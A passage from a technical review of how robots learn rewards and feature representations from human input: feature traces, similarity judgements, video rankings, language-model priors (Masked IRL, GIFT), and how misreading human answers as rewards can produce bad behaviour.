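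I expect a robot with a few well-chosen features to be closer to Hong and colleagues' favourable case, and one with a large neural network to be more at risk of Skalse and Abate's unfavourable one. Neither paper gives a way to tell which case applies to a particular robot and person.

### Mistaking means for ends

A wrong model of people's answers can produce the worst possible behaviour, even when every state is represented and the number of answers is unlimited. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M but returns it to the common state on the next step.

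Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The best policy is to keep trying for the goal, which yields an average reward of 0.97 per step. The worst is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, for an average of −1.

People who compare short clips often consider what is likely to happen next. They may prefer a clip that ends in the intermediate state because the goal is one step away. The usual comparison model assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the robot learns each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. With the common state set to zero, the numbers are as follows.

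| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 97 |
| Goal | 100 | 99 |

The robot can now collect a reward of 97 on every step by staying in the intermediate state. If it moves on to the goal, it gets 99 once and then spends about 100 steps in the common state. It therefore stays, and gets the lowest possible true reward.

Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching a promising state, but the agent loses that reward when it leaves and gains nothing by waiting. The learned reward gives the agent the full amount again on every step it stays there.

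A much smaller mistake is enough to keep the robot from trying for the goal. If the robot had the correct reward everywhere except for a reward of 5 in the intermediate state, staying there would give it 5 per step and trying for the goal only about 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing reward and value to any fixed degree, however slight, leads to the worst outcome in this example once M is large enough and ε small enough.

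They have proved this only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit but the states leading to them are easy to stay in. This happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Similarly, a household robot that learned to value a firm grip on the cup could keep holding it and never serve the coffee.

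The harm from treating people's answers as rewards depends on what the answers reflect. If they reflect how each action compares with the best one available, the optimal policy stays the same. But Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in earlier experiments when they learned only an approximation of this comparison.

### The conditions together

Before anyone gives a demonstration, the robot can check whether the options on a table span its features, because this depends only on the available routes. It is much harder to check whether the robot's model of the person is right, because a wrong model can fit the same demonstrations perfectly. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of their features, exact linear recovery of their representation guarantees the first condition in the table.

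| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressible | Some setting of the robot's reward matches the person's | The robot has no feature for body nearness | Adding or correcting features |
| Distinguishable | The differences between options span the features, or the environments pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test | Routes A and B change both kinds of nearness equally | Options that change the features separately, or further environments |
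| Correctly modelled person | The robot knows closely enough how people turn goals into choices and answers | The robot mistakes a step towards the goal for the goal | Evidence about how people plan and what they base their answers on |
| Sufficient coverage | The data contain enough informative choices in the situations that matter | 100 demonstrations barely separate a body penalty of 2 from one of 2.5 | Closer choices, and demonstrations in neglected situations |
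| Valid after transfer | Every reward that still fits the data leads to good behaviour in the new environment | A fuller cup always spills, and the robot has learned to like spills | Comparisons of outcomes, or demonstrations under more varied conditions |

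## How can people teach a robot the representation itself?

Demonstrations are a poor way to teach a robot a feature it lacks, because the robot has to learn both what matters and how much it matters from the same few examples. Several research groups have therefore had people teach the robot its features first and the task afterwards.

### Why features first?

A single feature is usually simpler to learn than a whole task. Nearness to a laptop depends only on the positions of the cup and laptop, while a reward for carrying coffee depends on every relevant feature and how much each one matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out that demonstrations also contain little information about situations people avoid. Someone protecting their laptop never holds a full cup over it, so the robot gets no data about the worst case.

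A feature can also remain useful when the goal changes. In the SIRL paper, Bobu and colleagues imagine a robot that should carry someone's favourite mug low over the table, so that the mug survives a slip. When steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's perception, the robot should stay high instead. Both goals depend on height above the table.

In one experiment in *Inducing Structure*, learning features first used less data than learning the reward end to end. The task depended on three features. The robot that learned features first received up to ten short movements for each feature plus three demonstrations of the task, and a network that learned the reward end to end received up to 30 demonstrations. The short movements were about half as long as the demonstrations, so the robot used roughly 1,100 recorded states and the network about 1,900. For a second task with the same features,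 the robot would need only about three more demonstrations, while the network might need another 30.

The task must be complicated enough for the advantage to appear. When the reward depended only on height above the table, the end-to-end network also learned it well with enough demonstrations.

### Teaching one feature at a time

The short movements in that experiment are called feature traces. To teach nearness to a laptop, the person holds the robot's gripper directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They only have to make sure the feature keeps falling along the way, and don't need to put a number on any position.

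Each trace gives the robot many comparisons, because every state should have a higher feature value than all the states after it. A trace with 31 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. The robot trains a neural network φ to predict the order of each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability P of the correct order, using each state's feature value in place of a trajectory's reward.

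The ordering loss is the sum of −log P over all the pairs. On its own it wouldn't relate one trace to another. If one trace leads north from the laptop and another leads east, a network could order both correctly and still treat 20 cm north as nearer than 5 cm east. The full loss is therefore

L = L_order + λ × L_equal

where L_equal is smallest when all traces start at the same value and end at the same value, and λ sets how much this counts. The person can also tell the robot that a trace starts or ends partway through the range.

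The 465 pairs provide much less information than 465 separate comparisons would, since they all come from one path. Traces in different directions and from different heights are more informative. The order of the states doesn't determine how steeply the feature falls. Values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put four states in the same order as 9, 4, 1 and 0, but a reward that adds up the feature along a path would be different for each set. How the feature falls between its highest and lowest values depends on the network and its training.

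When an expert did the teaching, the networks learned the shapes of the features well. On a real seven-joint arm, four traces were enough for height above the table and for nearness to a laptop. A more complicated feature penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them. It needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. Networks that received both positions and orientations picked up spurious correlations, so the researchers had to choose by hand which one of the two each network received.

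Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features with ten traces each. The pandemic ruled out using the real arm, so they dragged a simulated one with a mouse. Their features were far closer to the true ones than an untrained network's were, and the difference from the expert's features wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096). People who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had understood, even before they saw the result.

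How well these noisier features worked depended on how many of them the reward needed. When the robot lacked only one feature, having a novice teach it led to a better reward than end-to-end learning did. When novices taught all three features, there was no reliable advantage. The novices were at a disadvantage in this comparison because the end-to-end network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But they also had help, since the researchers told them which features to teach and an expert supplied the input that set the weights.

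A feature can also be correct but matter only some of the time. In the coffee example, a person may take route B around their laptop with a full cup and route A straight past it with an empty one. After these two demonstrations, a robot that ignores how full the cup is gives "short route" a probability of 0.81. A robot that knows nearness to the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is empty learns nothing about the laptop from the second demonstration, and gives "protect the laptop" a probability of 0.78.

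Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, call a feature that adjusts in this way a calibrated feature. Their robot starts with an ordinary feature, such as distance to a stove, and learns a function that computes an adjusted value from this feature and the full state. To teach it, the person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects that single feature, or that there is no difference. If the stove is off in both states, the right answer is "no difference", however close the robot is. The robot trains on the answers with the usual comparison formula and gives "no difference" answers ten times the weight of the others.

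In simulation, the robot asked 100 of these questions about one feature and then learned several rewards from preferences. It matched the accuracy of other methods with a tenth as many preference answers, and with five to ten answers it was up to 15% more accurate. The other methods also started with 100 answers, but those were about whole rewards. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the context.

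The robot needed someone to supply the original features, and it was told which one the context affected. When heat and fullness had continuous values, the learned features also didn't become completely flat when the stove was off or the cup was empty, which is the case that motivates the method. This happened because randomly chosen questions rarely covered those situations well.

### When people can't name the features

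Feature traces and questions about a single feature both require someone to name the feature. People who can't name it may still notice when two motions differ in a way that matters. SIRL uses such judgements by having people pick which two of three trajectories are most alike.

The robot trains a network to place similar trajectories close together. For a reference trajectory A, a similar one P and a dissimilar one N, the triplet loss is

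L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. The loss is zero once N is further from A than P is, by at least α. Neither of the two similar trajectories is a natural reference, so the robot computes the loss twice, using each in turn, and adds the results.

Suppose two trajectories avoid a laptop and a third passes over it. At first, the network places the first two at a squared distance of 5 from each other, and the third at a squared distance of 2 from the first and 7 from the second. With α = 1, the calculation for the first trajectory gives 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. The calculation for the second gives zero, because 5 − 7 + 1 is negative. Training then pulls the first trajectory towards the second and pushes it away from the third.

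Similarity judgements can reveal features that don't affect the person's current goal. Routes B and D in the coffee example have the same length and both avoid the laptop, so someone who cares only about protecting the laptop has no preference between them. But that person can still see that route D passes much closer to their body.

But the question becomes harder when several features change at once. Suppose the robot shows routes A, B and D. Route D avoids the laptop, like B, and passes close to the person, like A, so on these two features it is equally similar to both. Someone worried about their laptop that day might pair D with B, and someone worried about their own safety might pair it with A. The answer would then depend on the person's current goal, which the method was supposed to prevent. Some participants in the SIRL study reported difficulty weighing one feature against another,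 and some judged similarity differently depending on the angle they viewed the arm from.

The main alternative that needs no human input is to train a network to reconstruct trajectories. In SIRL's small grid world, this was a useful starting point, and similarity answers then improved on it. On the simulated arm, it did badly, and with 1,000 similarity answers, starting from the reconstruction network gave a worse final result than starting from scratch.

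Bobu and colleagues also tried learning a shared representation from the preferences of several simulated people. With the total number of answers fixed, using ten people worked better than using 50 in the grid world, because 1,000 answers divided among 50 people leaves only 20 for each. Similarity answers avoid this trade-off because they don't depend on any particular reward.

Answering hundreds of such questions is tedious, and it isn't what people want from a robot. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, look for the same information in the exploring people already do when they customize a robot. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. People could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, and try any that seemed promising.

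When someone saw a page of up to 100 options, the robot recorded which ones they tried and which they ignored. It then formed triplets of two options from one group and one from the other, and trained on them with the same triplet loss. This assumes that two ignored options have something in common, which is questionable because people may ignore one sound for being harsh and another for being dull. But with enough users, some of these accidental pairings should average out.

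Another 42 people ranked signals, and the researchers tested how well different embeddings predicted their choices. For videos and sounds, combining the exploration data with a network trained to reconstruct the signals gave the most accurate predictions. For head movements, a network trained on exploration data tied with one that had random weights. In a separate test with linear rewards, some version of the method was best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the version that used exploration data alone was best in only one.

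Reconstruction can be a poor guide to what head movements mean to people. Gestures for fear and excitement have quite different meanings, but a reconstruction network places them close together because they involve very similar joint movements.

### Learning what to look at in an image

SIRL's simulated arm received the exact positions of its joints and the objects. A robot with only a camera has to learn which parts of the image matter. In representation-aligned preference-based learning, or RAPL, Tian and colleagues use people's preferences to adjust a network that has already learned to recognise everyday images. They keep most of the network fixed and retrain its last layer, which turns each image into 32 numbers.

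The person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. The robot takes the best video as a reference and assumes that the middle one should be closer to it than the worst one is:

P(ranking) = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of two videos so that the overall difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Each video has a total weight of one, divided equally among its frames. A transport plan specifies how much of each frame's weight goes to each frame of the other video. The plan's score is the weight moved between two frames multiplied by the difference between their embeddings, summed over all pairs. The distance d is the lowest score of any plan.

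For example, suppose two videos have two frames each. Their first frames differ by 0.1 and their second frames by 0.3, while the first frame of each video differs from the second frame of the other by 0.9 and 0.8. Matching the frames in order gives an average difference of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, and matching them in the opposite order gives 0.85. The distance between the videos is the smaller value, 0.20.

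The same calculation gives the robot its reward. The robot compares its own video with one the person likes, and each frame's reward is minus that frame's share of the cost. In the example, the first frame gets −0.05 and the second gets −0.15. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn a separate function from features to reward, and it uses all the person's answers to learn the representation. However, the plan ignores the order of the frames, so a video of a robot bringing someone coffee has the same distance from any other video whether it plays forwards or backwards.

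Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL with simulated people. A Franka arm had to push two objects to a target together rather than one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL's reward led to success in about 70% of attempts, roughly the same as the true reward. With 100, 50 and 25 rankings, the rates were about 65%, 58% and 45%. A reward that a network learned directly from the same 150 rankings led to success in at most about 10% of attempts, and doubling the number of rankings helped only slightly. That network attended to the robot's arm and the background, whereas RAPL's network attended mainly to the objects and the target.

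The optimal transport reward wasn't enough by itself. Success stayed at 10% or below when it was combined with image networks that had received no human feedback. However, RAPL had ten expert videos to match, which the direct method didn't use. The direct method was also much more competitive in a simpler simulated world, so RAPL's advantage may be greatest when images contain many irrelevant details.

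In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL on a real robot arm with real human preferences. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a bag of crisps by the edge, and hold a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The robot already had a policy for each task but often did the task the wrong way. The researchers trained RAPL on 20 rankings per task, used its reward to generate another 200 rankings automatically, and adjusted the policy to fit those. The table shows the share of 15 test situations in which the user approved of the robot's behavior.

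| | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward learning, 20 | Direct reward learning, 60 | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Crisps | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The researchers conclude that RAPL needs a fifth as much human feedback. With 15 situations per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL's results for the cup and the crisps are about equal to those from 100 rankings by hand, but its fork result is worse. RAPL's advantage over direct learning with the same 20 rankings is much clearer.

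A person can also tell the robot what to disregard. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when a user asks for their glass one. The user sees the crash but cannot tell that the glass caused it.

The owner demonstrates the right motion once. The robot then makes the fewest changes to the image of the scene that would lead its own policy to produce roughly the demonstrated actions. If changing glass to ceramic is enough, the robot shows the owner this imagined success next to the real failure and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the robot copies the demonstration with every other known material and retrains on the copies. In one test environment, objects could be any of 81 colours, so a single answer about colour could turn one demonstration into dozens.

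The robot has to ask because the answer depends on the person. Someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup doesn't want the robot to bring it when they ask for a mug. In experiments with real users, Peng and colleagues found that seeing the imagined success helped people identify irrelevant changes more accurately, and that the robot then needed fewer demonstrations. The method requires a list of things that might change and a program that can edit them convincingly. A change must be irrelevant to both the goal and the motion. Someone may not care how large their mug is, but copying the same grip to a mug twice the size would teach the robot a grip that fails.

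### How much work is it for the person?

| Input | What the person needs to know | Amount in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Which feature to teach, and where it is high and low | 10 traces per feature |
| Similarity questions | Which motions seem alike | 100 answers from each of 10 people |
| Video rankings | Which result they prefer | 20 rankings per task |
| Questions about irrelevant changes | Whether a change should affect what the robot does | One demonstration per failure and a yes or no |
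| Exploration | What looks worth trying | About 73 tries from each of 25 people |
| Questions about context | How the situation affects a named feature | 100 answers per feature |

The number of answers is a poor measure of effort. Tian and colleagues report that 200 rankings for one real task took about a day, which is more than two minutes each if they mean an eight-hour day. Participants in *Context Matters* answered 250 questions in sessions of at most 90 minutes that also included surveys, so each answer took less than 22 seconds on average. They judged pictures of single states, which is much quicker than judging videos of a robot.

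Dennler and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of how long people take to give each kind of data. Trying out an option took 9 seconds on average, while choosing a favourite from three took 27. People were already trying out options to design the signals, so collecting this data added no work for them. But people explore because a robot is new to them, and they will produce little more of this data once they have settled on their favourite signals.

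Nobody has had the same people teach the same features in all these ways, so we can't reliably rank the methods by effort. I expect feature traces to take the least effort for a physical feature that a person can name, such as nearness to a laptop. They are of little use for a feature like comfort, because it's hard to know where to start the trace.

### Does the representation transfer?

The main argument for teaching features separately was that the robot could reuse them, and in simulation it could. Bobu and colleagues tested each SIRL embedding on 20 different rewards, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested theirs on ten rewards that the robot hadn't seen in training. In both cases, the new rewards were weighted sums of the same features as before. This is a fair test of whether a robot can cope when someone's priorities change, but it can't show what happens when a new task depends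 on something that never came up during teaching.

RAPL may be less reusable in this respect, because its rankings reflect a particular preference. If someone who wants to protect their laptop ranks the videos, the rankings don't train the network to track how close the cup comes to their body. When the person later wants to protect themselves, the representation may lack that information. The experiments with RAPL instead tested transfer to a different robot. A representation trained on videos of the Franka arm also worked for a Kuka arm, although the correlation between the learned and true rewards fell from 0.59 to 0.47. In a simpler simulation, success rose from about 60% to 80% when the new robot had a longer stick, which made it easier to keep the objects together.

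The exploration study provides better evidence of transfer between people than SIRL does. Unlike SIRL's participants, Kuri's users chose for themselves what to care about, and their exploration still helped predict what 42 other people liked.

People seem to agree less about when a feature matters. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked 12 people to teach a robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person. Six wanted broadly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. For distance from a hot stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own version. A robot could therefore start with a shared feature for distance, but it would still have to ask each person how the situation changes that feature. About 50 questions per feature may be enough, since participants' ratings of the result improved little between 50 and 100 questions.

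## Can language models tell a robot which features matter?

Much of what people have to teach a robot about a task is common knowledge. Almost anyone carrying coffee would worry more about spilling it on a laptop than on a nearby lamp, and nobody should have to answer 50 questions to teach a robot that. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can usually predict this concern because people have written so much about coffee damaging laptops. Researchers therefore use language models as a prior over which features people care about, so that the robot needs fewer demonstrations.

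The prior matters most when demonstrations can't distinguish between two goals, such as protecting a laptop and protecting a lamp that always stands next to it. If the robot starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, its probability for the laptop stays at 0.50. If it starts with a language model's estimate of 49 to 1 in favor of the laptop, the probability stays at 0.98, which is the right conclusion for nearly everyone.

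That conclusion is wrong for someone whose lamp is an heirloom and whose laptop is due for recycling. Suppose the lamp and laptop are later on separate tables, and this person goes straight past the laptop but takes the detour around the lamp, with the same lengths, penalties and β as in the earlier examples. Together, the two choices favour the lamp by about 55 to 1, which raises the probability of "protect the lamp" from 0.02 to 0.53. Repeating both raises it to 0.98. But if the robot had used the language model's answer to delete the lamp from its features, the prior for that goal would be zero, and no demonstration could raise it.

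### Three early methods

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) uses a language model to filter the input to a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The robot first turns its camera image into a list of objects, colours and textures. GPT-4 then classifies each item as relevant or irrelevant to the person's instruction. The robot converts the image into a mask that marks the relevant objects and blanks out everything else. It learns its policy from these masks, so the policy can't pick up spurious correlations with objects that were blanked out.

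In 13 simulated scenarios, with 10 to 50 demonstrations, these policies succeeded more often than ordinary cloning. They did about as well as policies built on features that 18 people picked by hand, and took those people significantly less time. The masks also helped the robot follow new instructions. After learning to fetch a tomato and an apple, it could respond to a request for "a fruit" because the language model identified which objects qualified.

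The filter works from the instruction, so it drops anything the person cares about but doesn't mention. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) infer these unspoken preferences from changes in behaviour. Suppose someone steers a robot to the bin twice to throw away a can. The first time, they drive it straight over a shirt on the floor, and the second time they go around a drill. The instruction was the same both times, so it doesn't explain the detour. The robot sends GPT-4 a description of how the two scenes differ, along with the fact that the behaviour changed, and GPT-4 returns possible preferences with a probability for each. "Avoid electronics" would explain the detour. In a demonstration on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the robot avoided a laptop although it had only been shown avoiding a drill.

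If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the person instead. The researchers measure the spread by its entropy and set the threshold at 1.0, so three equally likely explanations would trigger a question, but a split of 80%, 10% and 10% wouldn't. Entropy was higher for personal matters, such as someone's favourite food, than for widely shared preferences, such as avoiding hot objects. For preferences that 12 participants supplied, asking led to better policies than guessing. The evidence that guessing helps is weaker. Across nine tasks with widely shared preferences, it tended to help, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four.

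Both methods produce policies. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used a language model to build the features of a reward. The robot starts with one feature, distance to the goal, and repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the weights to the demonstrations with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Plan the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
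3. If this trajectory is close enough to a demonstration, stop.
4. Otherwise, give the language model both trajectories, ask which missing feature best explains the difference, have it write code to compute that feature, and return to step 1.

The language model only proposes features, and the demonstrations determine how much each one matters. The table shows how well this worked for a simulated arm carrying coffee to new goal positions, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best).

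| Missing feature | Contrast with demonstrations | All features guessed at the start | Features and weights both guessed | Raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Tilt of cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

With so few demonstrations, a reward learned from the raw state was barely better than choosing a trajectory at random, which scored between 0.36 and 0.39. Using a language model's general knowledge alone worked much better. Comparing trajectories improved the results further in three of the four cases, because a language model that has only a task description tends to suggest many irrelevant features. In the fourth case, distance to a person, the task description alone worked just as well.

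These scores depend on information that a real robot wouldn't have. The researchers decided when to stop by comparing trajectories using the true features, which the robot is trying to find.

### Masked IRL

Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" tells the robot which parts of the scene to attend to and, by implication, which to ignore. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses the information about what to ignore to train a reward network. The network takes a state s and an instruction ℓ and outputs a reward r(s | ℓ), so one network can serve many preferences.

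The robot's task is to hand over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. Each state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. GPT-4o receives an instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

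During training, the robot adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and checks whether the reward changes. The masking loss is

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where m_j is the mark for number j and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number. The factor 1 − m_j removes the relevant numbers from the sum. The network minimises

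L_IRL + λ × L_mask

where L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss, which is low when the demonstrations are probable, and λ sets how much the masking loss counts.

Suppose the network has learned to give a weight of 0.8 to the person's position along the table, although the instruction was only about the laptop. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the reward by an average of 0.4 in each state. With λ = 10, the value used in the simulations, this adds 4 to the loss per state. The network can avoid this penalty only by ignoring the person's position, so training pushes it to do that unless using the position makes the demonstrations probable enough to outweigh the penalty.

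That exception protects the robot from the language model's mistakes. If every number marked irrelevant were set to zero instead, the network could not learn about the laptop when GPT-4o wrongly marked it as irrelevant. In the experiments, zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the masking loss worked with both.

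The mask doesn't remove every spurious correlation. It has to keep the gripper's position, so the network could still learn to avoid one spot on the table instead of the laptop. Only demonstrations with the laptop in different places can prevent this, and Hwang and colleagues used 20 arrangements of the objects.

Their simulated people cared about up to five features: distance to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where every weight is 0. The researchers trained the network on 40 of these, fine-tuned it on 30 others and tested how often it ranked two new trajectories correctly. The same network without the masking loss needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers required up to 33% more demonstrations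 than using the masking loss.

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" without saying from what, or just "table". In these cases, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between its start and end points. If the demonstration passes further from the laptop than the shortest path does, "stay away" probably means "stay away from the laptop". The model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

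The next table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were actually relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked. F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

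Clarifying an instruction produced a much tighter mask, but recall fell slightly, presumably because a wrong clarification removes the object the person meant. On preferences the network hadn't trained on, combining clarified instructions with the masking loss raised the win rate (the share of pairs ranked correctly) by 21.4% over ambiguous instructions without masks. This test covered only six simple preferences, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarifications, so the result looks a little better than it would in normal use.

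Two experts used a real robot arm to give 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The robot then chose among recorded trajectories, and the researchers measured how far its choice fell short of the best one. Compared with using no masks, GPT-4o's masks reduced this shortfall by 44.8% and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%, so a better language model would have helped.

### GIFT

Masked IRL can get a robot to attend to the laptop, but the next table may have a camera and no laptop. *GIFT* (generalizing intent for flexible test-time rewards) handles objects that weren't in the demonstrations by changing the description of the new scene, while leaving the learned reward as it is.

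The robot first learns a reward from demonstrations in the usual way. It then gives GPT-4o pairs of trajectories from the same scenes, one that the person preferred and one from a default planner, and asks what the person was trying to achieve. When the robot meets a new scene, GPT-4o compares each new object with the training objects in light of this intent. It matches the new object to the training object with the same role, or labels it a "distractor" if it has none. The robot scores a new trajectory ξ′ as

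new reward(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where R is the reward it learned earlier, and f swaps each new object for its match while leaving all positions unchanged.

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to put a paintbrush in a backpack, and now finds a toothbrush and some modelling clay on the table. The toothbrush is the closest match to a paintbrush by name. It also looks similar, but so would a dish scrubber or a broomstick. The clay has neither a similar name nor a similar appearance, but it has the same role as the paintbrush if the person is packing for an art class.

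| New object | Match if the intent is "pack art supplies" | Match if the intent is "set aside painting supplies" |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | Distractor | Distractor |
| Modelling clay | Paintbrush | Distractor |
| Easel | Paintbrush | Paintbrush |

If the learned reward gives 3 points for packing a paintbrush and none for packing a distractor, then a robot told to "pack art supplies" gets 3 points for packing the clay and none for the toothbrush. A robot that matched objects by name would get the points for the toothbrush instead. If the instruction changes to "set aside painting supplies", packing the clay earns nothing, even though the clay and the learned reward are the same.

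The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. A robot arm had to keep liquids away from things that water would damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack with either art supplies or reading material, and fill a drawer with either valuables or electronics. They compared GIFT with matching by appearance, matching by name, and matching by a language model that wasn't given the intent. They again measured the share of trajectory pairs the robot ranked correctly. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% for the backpack and the drawer, and by 7% for the other two.

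Knowing the intent helps more in the backpack and drawer tasks because the same objects can belong together for different reasons. For example, a metal paintbrush could be grouped with a wooden pencil as art supplies or with a screwdriver as metal objects. Without the intent, the language model often treated relevant objects as distractors. On a real robot arm, with intents inferred from real demonstrations, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables, as the person would have wanted.

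The researchers also offer a bound on the error that the swaps can introduce:

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L × Σ (1 − K)

K is the similarity between each new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. This offers limited reassurance because R(ξ′) is the learned reward's score for the unfamiliar scene, and GIFT was designed because such scores are unreliable. K also depends on the inferred intent, so if the intent is wrong, the robot can give the highest similarity, K = 1, to a match with an object that the person doesn't want packed.

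### Too broad or too narrow

When someone carries coffee around a laptop, they may be trying to avoid that laptop, to avoid electronics, or to keep liquid away from anything it could damage. GIFT acknowledges that a language model may vary unpredictably between these levels of generality. Its prompt contains competing instructions, since it requires specific motives, in capital letters, but also categories instead of named objects. The method also can't yet detect when its inference about intent is uncertain.

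Their check on the inferred intents could miss such errors. They measured how similar each inferred intent's sentence embedding was to that of the true intent, and found the inferred intents closer than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects". But "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" are also similar sentences, even though only the first includes the clay.

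The GIFT experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models far surpass. A stronger model should keep to a suitable level more consistently and make fewer odd matches. It still couldn't tell which intent is right when the demonstrations fit more than one. Someone who packs only a paintbrush may be packing for painting or for art in general. If they also packed a sketchbook, painting alone would no longer fit. A stronger model might notice the ambiguity and ask, but the person would have to resolve it.

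Broad categories can also group objects that the robot should treat differently. When the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* widens a laptop feature to all electronics, one weight covers both an expensive laptop and a pocket calculator. GIFT has the same problem, since every object matched to the paintbrush inherits the paintbrush's reward. It also can't give a new object a role that no training object had. If the training scenes contained only a laptop and harmless clutter, the robot can only treat a sleeping cat as one or the other.

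### What the scene description leaves out

These methods need a description of the scene in words or labelled numbers. In simulation, the researchers supplied it. GIFT received the names of the objects, Masked IRL received exact positions, and the language-guided policies used the simulator's outlines of every object. When Peng and colleagues moved to the Spot robot, most of the failures they observed in both studies occurred because the software found an object but couldn't caption it properly.

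Better image recognition should remove many of these errors, but it will help less with features that are hard to put into words, such as how gently to set down a cup. The first language-guided method also relied on the relevant features being visible in a single image, which excludes features of the motion itself and facts that no image shows, such as a lamp being an heirloom.

### Typical preferences and unusual people

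Peng and colleagues state that their contrastive method works only when the language model's prior matches the behaviour the person wants. The preference-conditioned paper adds that internet text, which makes up most of the training data, doesn't represent people's preferences around the world. Better training data could give a model a fairer picture of different groups, but knowing what most people in a town like to eat doesn't reveal one person's favourite food.

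Having the robot ask when entropy is high solves only part of this problem. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about people in general. If someone steers the robot around a drill because it is borrowed, but the model gives "avoid electronics" a probability of 90%, the robot won't ask. It will then avoid the person's own laptop and drive over a borrowed shirt. The robot is least likely to ask when a preference is unusual but the behaviour has an obvious explanation, and a stronger model may give that explanation an even higher probability.

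The language model's common sense becomes a problem mainly when it has to fill in something the person left unsaid. Some of the 242 preferences in *Masked IRL* are odd, such as wanting the coffee as close to the laptop as possible. The robot could still learn them, because the instruction stated them and the language model only had to work out which numbers they involved.

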